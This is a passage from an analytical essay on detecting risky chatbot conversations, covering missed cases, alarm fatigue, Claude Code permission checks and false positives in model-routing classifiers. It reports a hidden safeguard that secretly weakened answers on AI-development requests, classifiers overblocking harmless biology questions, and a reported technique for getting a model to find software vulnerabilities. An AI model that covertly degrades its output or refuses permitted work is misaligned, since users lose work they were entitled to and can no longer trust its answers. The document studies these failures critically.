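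The size of the middle range depends on the substitute, which has to be good enough to satisfy honest users but too weak to help attackers much. One model may not suit every subject. Fable 5 and 5.1 fall back to Opus 5 for biology and chemistry but to the older Opus 4.8 for hacking, presumably because Anthropic considers Opus 5 too capable at hacking.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs an additional automated check when a request about cybersecurity or biology looks risky, and the answer continues if the request passes. A user who doesn't want to wait can retry with Luna, which is less capable and doesn't go through this check. OpenAI says this control never switches models without telling the user. If an account has sent many risky-looking requests, the checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to the stronger models. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide by splitting a project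 into innocent-looking pieces, but a security professional may then have to wait for answers to unrelated questions.

Some users need a better conversation but also have to be denied information. For example, a user who is thinking of suicide may ask which drugs are lethal and in what amount. Switching to a model that is simply more capable or simply less capable meets only one of these two requirements. The "always-help" tendency that Gao and colleagues found would be especially dangerous here. Sword Health's harm-to-others class raises the same difficulty, since a man who describes wanting to hurt his brother may be frightened of himself and also want advice on how to do it. For such cases, a company needs a responder that is better at talking to people in distress and strict about what information it gives them, and it has to test those two abilities separately.

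## Finding the cases that are missed

Even a good responder can only help the people who reach it. Missed cases are harder to count than false flags, because every false flag goes into a queue or interrupts a conversation, while a missed case often looks like any other conversation until somebody searches for it or the harm becomes public.

A system can fail at three stages. The detector may never flag a case, the company may not act on the flag, or the responder may act too late or badly. The fix depends on which of these happened, because a better classifier won't help a person whose flag a reviewer dismissed.

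### Never flagged

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's alerts at a score of 6 or more with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

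| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. The probability that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

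The model was even less useful than its sensitivity of 33 per cent suggests, because only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom doctors were treating too late.

Wong and colleagues could count the 1,709 missed patients because the hospital's records showed who had developed sepsis. Such records can be misleading, because prompt treatment sometimes prevents the outcome that a flag correctly predicted. But a chatbot company usually has no such records, and it seldom learns what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

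Researchers can get around this by simulating users whose state of mind they already know. Transluce did so in its August 2026 study, which scored chatbots on 14 behaviours related to mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction and farewell notes, even when they should have noticed the user's distress. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said models are poor at detecting such distress and do the task anyway.

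Failing to detect danger and responding badly to it are separate failures. A model that polishes a farewell note without mentioning the danger probably did not detect it. But Transluce found that models increasingly urge the user to seek support and supply the note in the same reply. These models have detected the danger, so a more sensitive detector would not help. An audit that only searched replies for a hotline number would count such a reply as a success.

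Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice on high-risk conversations, found a similar weakness. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic tested six major models on them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than hints of it. They did worse on eating disorders, where a user may present the illness as discipline or a fitness plan.

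Some users deliberately hide the danger they are in. *Beyond Simulations* describes a user who had explained a private code to Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the strength of the urge, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages because they didn't explicitly mention self-harm. The chat model understood the code and gave crisis resources.

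### Flagged but not acted on

Hospital staff sometimes see that a patient meets the criteria for calling the rapid response team and still don't call it. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) found that 42 per cent of patients with dangerously abnormal vital signs at an Australian health service did not get the response they should have. Of the staff, 69 per cent knew that their patient met the criteria, and 76 per cent were quite or very concerned. In interviews, they gave mainly social and cultural reasons for not calling. In MERIT, a large trial of rapid response teams, staff also often failed to call the team.

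#### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, according to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). It banned the account instead.

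The detector worked, and a person reviewed the flag. OpenAI enforced its rules by banning her, but it did not alert anyone who could have visited her. The ban also made OpenAI lose track of her, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

The reason nobody called the police in June 2025 is disputed. OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and that management decided against contacting the police. Survivors who sued in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat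 and recommended reporting it, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs took part in the decision or that public relations played any role.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If reviewers correctly applied a threshold that was too high, OpenAI can lower it. If they recommended a report and somebody overruled them, new criteria will achieve little unless the company also changes who decides. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help outsiders assess how serious the warning signs were, but they probably won't show who made the decision.

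OpenAI has since changed its criteria. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that a case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. That month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* described an in-depth investigation for the most serious cases, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult ones. OpenAI still notifies the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to the company's protocols in April and began work on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's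 *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

A company that loosens its referral criteria should also reread the cases it closed under the old ones, starting with those that came closest to a referral. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before O'Leary's letter, and so before the shooting. If it had reread its closed cases under looser criteria then, it might have found the June account in time to act. Solomon has said that OpenAI will apply its new standards retroactively, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

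Hindsight also makes it easy to say that a case would qualify today. A fairer test would mix the June file with several hundred other closed files and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise it. This would show whether they refer the June file and how many other people they would send the police to.

### Acted on too late or badly

A hospital that counts only calls to its rapid response team would record a late call as a successful escalation. In *Delayed Rapid Response Team Activation Is Associated With Increased Hospital Mortality, Morbidity, and Length of Stay in a Tertiary Care Institution*, Barwise, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2016) examined 1,725 Mayo Clinic patients for whom the team was called. For 57 per cent of them, the call came more than an hour after the first warning sign. Of those patients, 15 per cent died in hospital, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Adjusting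 for other differences between the groups reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it, though the study can't prove that the delay caused the extra deaths.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents may have a similar problem with timing. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October. According to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, some of these conversations lasted up to an hour, and in one the tester wrote about needing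 a plan to "end it".

The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says. Such a system would raise fewer false alarms over a single dark joke, but it would be late to raise an alert when a teenager discloses a crisis for the first time.

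OpenAI disclosed after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on newly linked accounts. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after that period. Even a delay of a few hours matters, because some parents will link an account because they are already worried. Outsiders can't tell whether the detector failed to flag these accounts, a reviewer dismissed the flags, or the alerts were not yet switched on, but OpenAI could find out from its own logs.

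In the same tests, when clinical reviewers judged that a prompt warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33 per cent of the time before the launch and 23 per cent afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent, although ChatGPT recommended a trusted adult more often. The testers used the same prompts each time, so harder questions don't explain the decline. But OpenAI also updated its models in August, so the teen mode may not be the cause. The Institute gets part of its funding from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates.

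### Counting misses on Ash

A company can measure its misses only by checking conversations that its detector did not flag. *Beyond Simulations*, a study of Ash, is one of the largest published attempts to do this for a chatbot built for mental health. Ash's chat model can give crisis resources in its reply, and a separate safety classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with similar resources. The researchers counted a real case as an end-to-end miss if neither the model nor the classifier provided crisis resources.

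The AI judge read 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. Clinicians checked the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Real cases that the classifier missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
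| Missed cases where the chat model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

If all 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged were real cases, the classifier caught 456 of the 536 that the judge found, or 85 per cent. This is an upper limit, because no clinician read those 456 and some were probably false flags. The true figure may be much lower. The clinicians' random sample of 600 conversations contained six real cases, which suggests about 200 among the full 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of 200, it caught only 60 per cent. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only six cases.

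The chat model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, so few of them became end-to-end misses. A company that tested only its classifier would therefore think Ash was much less safe than it is. Testing only the classifier can also make a product look safer than it is, because the classifier can correctly flag a conversation in which the banner or the reply is useless.

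The three remaining cases all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of a session. Another agreed to contact somebody but got no hotline number until two sessions later. Ash talked the third out of self-harm without giving crisis resources, though this user had received them a week earlier and got them again three days later. That user left feedback saying the urge had gone away.

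The third conversation may not have been a failure. The researchers counted it as one because Ash didn't give crisis resources. By the same measure, a reply that gave a hotline number but misjudged everything else would be a success. *Beyond Simulations* acknowledges that a generic crisis script is no substitute for appropriate clinical engagement, so its three failures are best read as three cases where crisis resources were missing.

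Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth author's research. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data, who may differ from users who had not. The transcripts are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check the labels.

### The rule of three

None of the six real cases in the random sample was an end-to-end miss. From this, *Beyond Simulations* uses a shortcut called the rule of three to calculate that the miss rate is at most 0.5 per cent.

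Suppose that a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a result this clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

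With 600 conversations, the bound is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5 per cent. If the reviewers had found one failure, it would have been about 4.7 ÷ 600, or 0.8 per cent.

The 0.5 per cent is a share of all conversations, including the 594 with no danger to miss. Only 1 per cent of the sample were real cases, so if Ash missed a case in 0.5 per cent of all conversations, it would be missing half of the people at risk, and the sample can't rule that out.

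The miss rate among people at risk must be calculated with n = 6. The shortcut is inaccurate for such a small number, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 39 per cent. The usual two-sided 95 per cent interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, has an upper bound of 46 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with a system that misses anywhere from none to nearly half of its real cases.

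The larger audit is more reassuring. It found three misses in 20,000 conversations, which is 1.5 per cent of the real cases if there were about 200. But this assumes that the judge found every miss. *Beyond Simulations* allows for an imperfect judge by dividing the three misses by the judge's lowest plausible sensitivity, 54 per cent, which gives about 5.5 misses. That correction works only if Ash handles the cases the judge overlooks as well as it handles the others, and a message obscure enough to get past the judge may well get past the chat model too.

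The per-conversation bound is even less informative for a general chatbot. If 0.15 per cent of conversations involve risk, a random sample of 600 has a 41 per cent chance of containing no real cases. With such a sample, a system that missed every person in danger would pass the test with a bound of 0.5 per cent.

To show that a system misses fewer than 5 per cent of real cases, reviewers need about 60 real cases with no misses among them. At a base rate of 0.15 per cent, a random sample would need about 40,000 conversations to contain that many. At three minutes each, reading them would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one clinician.

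The same equation limits what the test of parental alerts can prove. If none of 13 new accounts produced an alert, the true alert rate for such accounts could still be as high as 21 per cent. That would be a poor rate for parents to rely on, but the test would not show that the rate is zero.

### Sampling below the threshold

Reviewers can find more missed cases with the same effort by concentrating on conversations that the detector nearly flagged. In the first section's example of a million conversations, the detector flagged 11,365 and left 988,635 unflagged, including 120 of the 1,500 real cases. Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and contain 90 of the missed cases, and that reviewers have time to read 4,000 conversations.

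If they choose the 4,000 at random from everything unflagged, they should find about 0.5 real cases on average. If they take 3,000 from just below the threshold and 1,000 from the rest, they should expect to find 13 or 14.

| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 968,635 |
| Missed cases among them | 90 | 30 |
| Conversations that reviewers read | 3,000 | 1,000 |
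| Missed cases they should find | 13.5 | 0.03 |
| Conversations that each one read represents | 6.7 | 969 |

The last row shows the estimate based on these finds. If the reviewers find 14 missed cases just below the threshold, each represents 6.7 conversations, so the estimate is about 93, close to the true 90. Dividing 14 by the 4,000 conversations would greatly exaggerate the overall miss rate, because the reviewers deliberately read the most suspicious ones.

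One check of this kind covered the 318 September conversations that the Ash judge flagged in only one or two of its four readings, and it found no end-to-end misses. The judge had flagged all three known misses in at least three readings. For Ash, at least, lowering the judge's threshold would not have found any more.

This kind of sampling is much less informative about conversations that the detector scores as plainly safe. In the example, the reviewers will almost certainly find no cases in the 1,000 they read from this group. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 2,900 missed cases, far more than the actual total in all million conversations. This group could easily include a farewell note that looks like an ordinary writing task, or a message in a private code.

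Finding those cases takes a second detector that uses different evidence. The Ash judge serves this purpose, because it reads the whole conversation and clinicians check where it disagrees with the classifier. The overlap between two detectors can also give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose that, after clinicians have checked every flag, both detectors have caught 400 real cases, the judge alone has caught another 80 and the classifier alone another 20. If their misses are independent, the number that both missed is

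80 × 20 ÷ 400 = 4.

Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to miss the same cases, as two language models often do.

Users sometimes mention a crisis that the detector missed. If someone writes "I tried to kill myself last week", the company has reason to review that person's earlier conversations and check whether the detector fired, who saw the flag and what the chatbot replied. Finding cases this way doesn't depend on the detector having flagged anything, but it only covers people who survived, came back to the same account and chose to mention the attempt.

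## Alarm fatigue and the cost of false alarms

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more real cases but also sends more false flags to whoever has to answer them. People who receive many needless alarms may start to answer slowly or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient at an American hospital who died in 2010 after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

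### Matching the response to the odds

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured the effect in a laboratory experiment (*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). They gave 138 students a task that needed close attention and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so when half were true, they answered about half. The other 10 per cent answered all of the alarms or none.

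Matching is a poor strategy for somebody who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, answering every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time. Matching, which here means answering three in four alarms at random, is right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and leaves a quarter of the true alarms unanswered.

If reviewers at a chatbot company behaved this way, the share of real cases they acted on would depend on the share of flags that are real. The table compares two detectors on the earlier example of a million conversations, 1,500 of them with real risk, if reviewers match exactly and can't tell real flags from false ones.

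| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.9% |
| True flags | 1,380 | 900 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are real | 12% | 47% |
| Real cases that reviewers act on | 168 | 427 |

The strict detector misses five times as many people as the other one, yet more than twice as many get help when it is used. Real reviewers would do better with either detector, because they can read the conversations and recognise many of the urgent ones. But the example shows that the cost rule for setting thresholds is incomplete. It assigns a fixed penalty to each needless escalation, but when people answer the flags, each false one can also weaken their response to the real ones.

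### Measurements in hospitals

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 per cent were false. One patient accounted for 45 per cent of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

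A true alarm can also be unnecessary. The monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, excluding those for one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. The study measured the number and accuracy of the alarms but not how staff responded, so it can't show whether anyone had alarm fatigue.

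*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. The researchers filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 13 per cent of alarms about a patient's condition needed action in intensive care, and 1 per cent on the general ward. Whenever a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared that time with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

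| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

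In a statistical model of the same data, response times rose from 2.8 to 5.3 and then 8.5 minutes in intensive care, and from 7.7 to 11.5 and then 15.6 minutes on the ward. In the ward's raw figures, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slow responses became much slower, and after 80 or more needless alarms a tenth of responses took over an hour. A company that tracks only its reviewers' median response time could miss the same problem.

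The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. A nurse may come late because another patient needs her, or because she already knows why this child's monitor keeps sounding.

A larger study from the same group made such adjustments and got a different result. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, of which just 50 needed action. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other things did:

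| | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier alarm from the same patient had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if none had |
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| The nurse had one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| The nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with a year or more |

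*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses came in under a minute on average when an alarm needed action. They seem to have been good at judging which alarms mattered, although 50 alarms is a small sample. Responses also slowed a little with every hour of the shift, which looks more like ordinary tiredness than alarm fatigue.

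An unanswered alarm is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another study of a children's ward. Nurses there decided not to respond to 67 per cent of alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room.

The larger Philadelphia study is the better evidence, and it counts against the idea that the number of false alarms alone slows nurses down. Its results are compatible with the students' behaviour if nurses estimate the odds that an alarm is real separately for each patient and each kind of alarm. A chatbot company can apply this by telling reviewers why the detector fired and what happened after the same user's earlier flags. In the 2015 study, the text message to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

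#### Reminders on a doctor's screen

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of why doctors ignore computer alerts. One is overload, where doctors receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. The study analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York between 2010 and 2013.

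The results fit overload better than desensitisation. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference. Desensitisation would predict that clinicians accept a new reminder less often over time, but six newly introduced reminders showed no such pattern. The researchers could learn little from the drug warnings, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them.

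If extra reminders really cause the 30 per cent drop, then beyond some point adding another reduces the total number that clinicians accept. With n reminders per visit, the total is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit, so a fourth would have reduced the number accepted.

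The drop may have other causes. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Clicking "accept" also doesn't prove that a reminder was right. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers haven't established how strongly alarm load affects fatigue or agreed on how to measure it.

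### Who gets tired in an AI system

A model that responds to flags doesn't tire, so it reviews the ten-thousandth false flag of the day as carefully as the first. Fatigue becomes a problem again when a person receives the flags.

Company reviewers are in much the same position as the nurses. At a specificity of 85 per cent, 0.9 per cent of the flags they received from the detector in the earlier example would be real, which is close to the 1 per cent of alarms that needed action on the Philadelphia group's ward.

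Parents get far fewer alerts, so overload is unlikely. But they have little else to judge the system by, and a father whose first two alerts turned out to be about song lyrics may well assume the third is too.

The best measurements come from people who supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, traditionally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presents. The figures don't prove that users approve single commands carelessly, because most commands are safe and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

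Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They rejected only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of a person to check each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

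The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout the session. This is good evidence that fatigue affects people but not classifiers. However, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the testers' poor result, since they approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may already have had a habit of approving everything, and others may not have understood the command.

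Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943, or 89.6 per cent.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

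Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had already either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Counting approvals would miss this, because users who have turned off permission requests no longer approve or reject anything.

### What false alarms cost users

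When a chatbot switches models without a good reason, the user gets a reply from a model they did not choose. Many ChatGPT users objected to this in September 2025, when OpenAI began testing its safety router. According to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that harmless emotional messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Some critics found this patronising and complained that it made protecting children hard to distinguish from restricting everybody.

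Paying customers also complained that they could not turn the router off, even though they had selected a particular model. *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, by Nield, quotes one user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI explained that the receiving models were designed to handle such subjects with extra care.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions among people with AI companions. The 60 threads about automatic rerouting were even more negative than the 89 about refusals and safety guardrails, with effect sizes of −1.12 and −0.91 respectively. These users were unusually attached to a particular model, so they probably minded rerouting more than most people would. But they may also be more likely than most to talk to a chatbot when in distress, which makes their objections hard to dismiss.

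Making the substitute model warmer might not satisfy users who are annoyed by the switch. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, five times each, and scored 2,100 replies. Users had complained that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy, but empathy scores did not change. The models differed in caution, including how readily they gave advice and how early they detected a crisis. If users experience caution as coldness, they are partly annoyed by the caution that the switch is meant to provide.

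#### False positives on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that flagged many harmless requests and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, on average, included such a fallback. That figure includes justified fallbacks, so false alarms affected at most that share of sessions. The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at launch, so a biologist could trigger the classifier repeatedly, while most programmers never encountered it.

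The company accepted so many false positives for two reasons. First, it wanted to release the model quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access for everybody by weeks or months. Second, it wanted to deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". With this margin, an attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier usually reaches only harmless requests.

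The margin soon grew, after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded to their report on 12 June by placing export controls on the model. Anthropic withdrew it and trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the extra false positives added little protection against that technique, though accepting them helped Anthropic put the model back on sale on 1 July.

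In August the company narrowed its biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

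The size of the reduction suggests that the great majority of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's present standards. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rates for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better detector and how much from accepting more risk.

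#### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made its answers less effective, without notifying the user, when a classifier detected a request about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety report and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage".

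Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

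The number of false positives therefore trades off against the harm each one does. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request or use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days building on it. Because nobody could tell which answers were affected, researchers also had reason to distrust the other 99.97 per cent.

The case for switching models quietly is stronger when a user is in distress, because a notice that a safety system has taken over could make them feel judged at a bad moment. The objection to the hidden safeguard was that it secretly made answers worse, which doesn't apply if the substitute model is better for that user. A company could explain the switch in its settings and name the active model on each reply, without interrupting the conversation to announce it.

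### Hiding distress

Needless escalation can also discourage people from speaking openly. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly being hospitalised against their will, and some expected this even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were less common reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced.

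The researchers asked only people who had concealed something, so the study can't show how common concealment is. Therapy clients are also an imperfect guide to chatbot users, because a therapist can start the process of hospital admission and switching to another model has no comparable consequence. Some people may tell a chatbot things because no person is listening. That advantage would disappear if they thought a reviewer, a parent or the police might be listening.

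ChatGPT users worked out within days which subjects triggered the router, and people who know the triggers can avoid them. If one in ten of the 1,500 people at risk in the earlier example stopped mentioning their risk, a detector with a sensitivity of 92 per cent would flag 138 fewer of them, which is more than the 120 it misses when everybody speaks openly. Reading more conversations would not reveal these people, because their messages would not mention the risk.

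People who fear a police visit will also hide thoughts that would have led only to a better reply, so an aggressive policy at the top of a tiered system can reduce the number of people who reach the gentler tiers. A company can limit this by calling the police only when danger is immediate and explaining in advance what leads to a call. The explanation has to be true, because one widely reported needless visit could stop people from believing it.

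### Reducing the load

The most direct remedy is to have a second check clear false flags before a person sees them. Claude Code's auto mode does this. According to Anthropic, a fast first stage flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower stage that reasons about each flag reduces this to 0.4 per cent, or from 850 false alarms to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions. The second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6 to 17 per cent, though this was measured on only 52 real examples of an agent exceeding its instructions.

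Auto mode also limits how much its remaining false alarms disrupt the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude first looks for a safer way to do the task. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so it interrupts the user only when there is some evidence that something is wrong.

#### Tiers and interruptions

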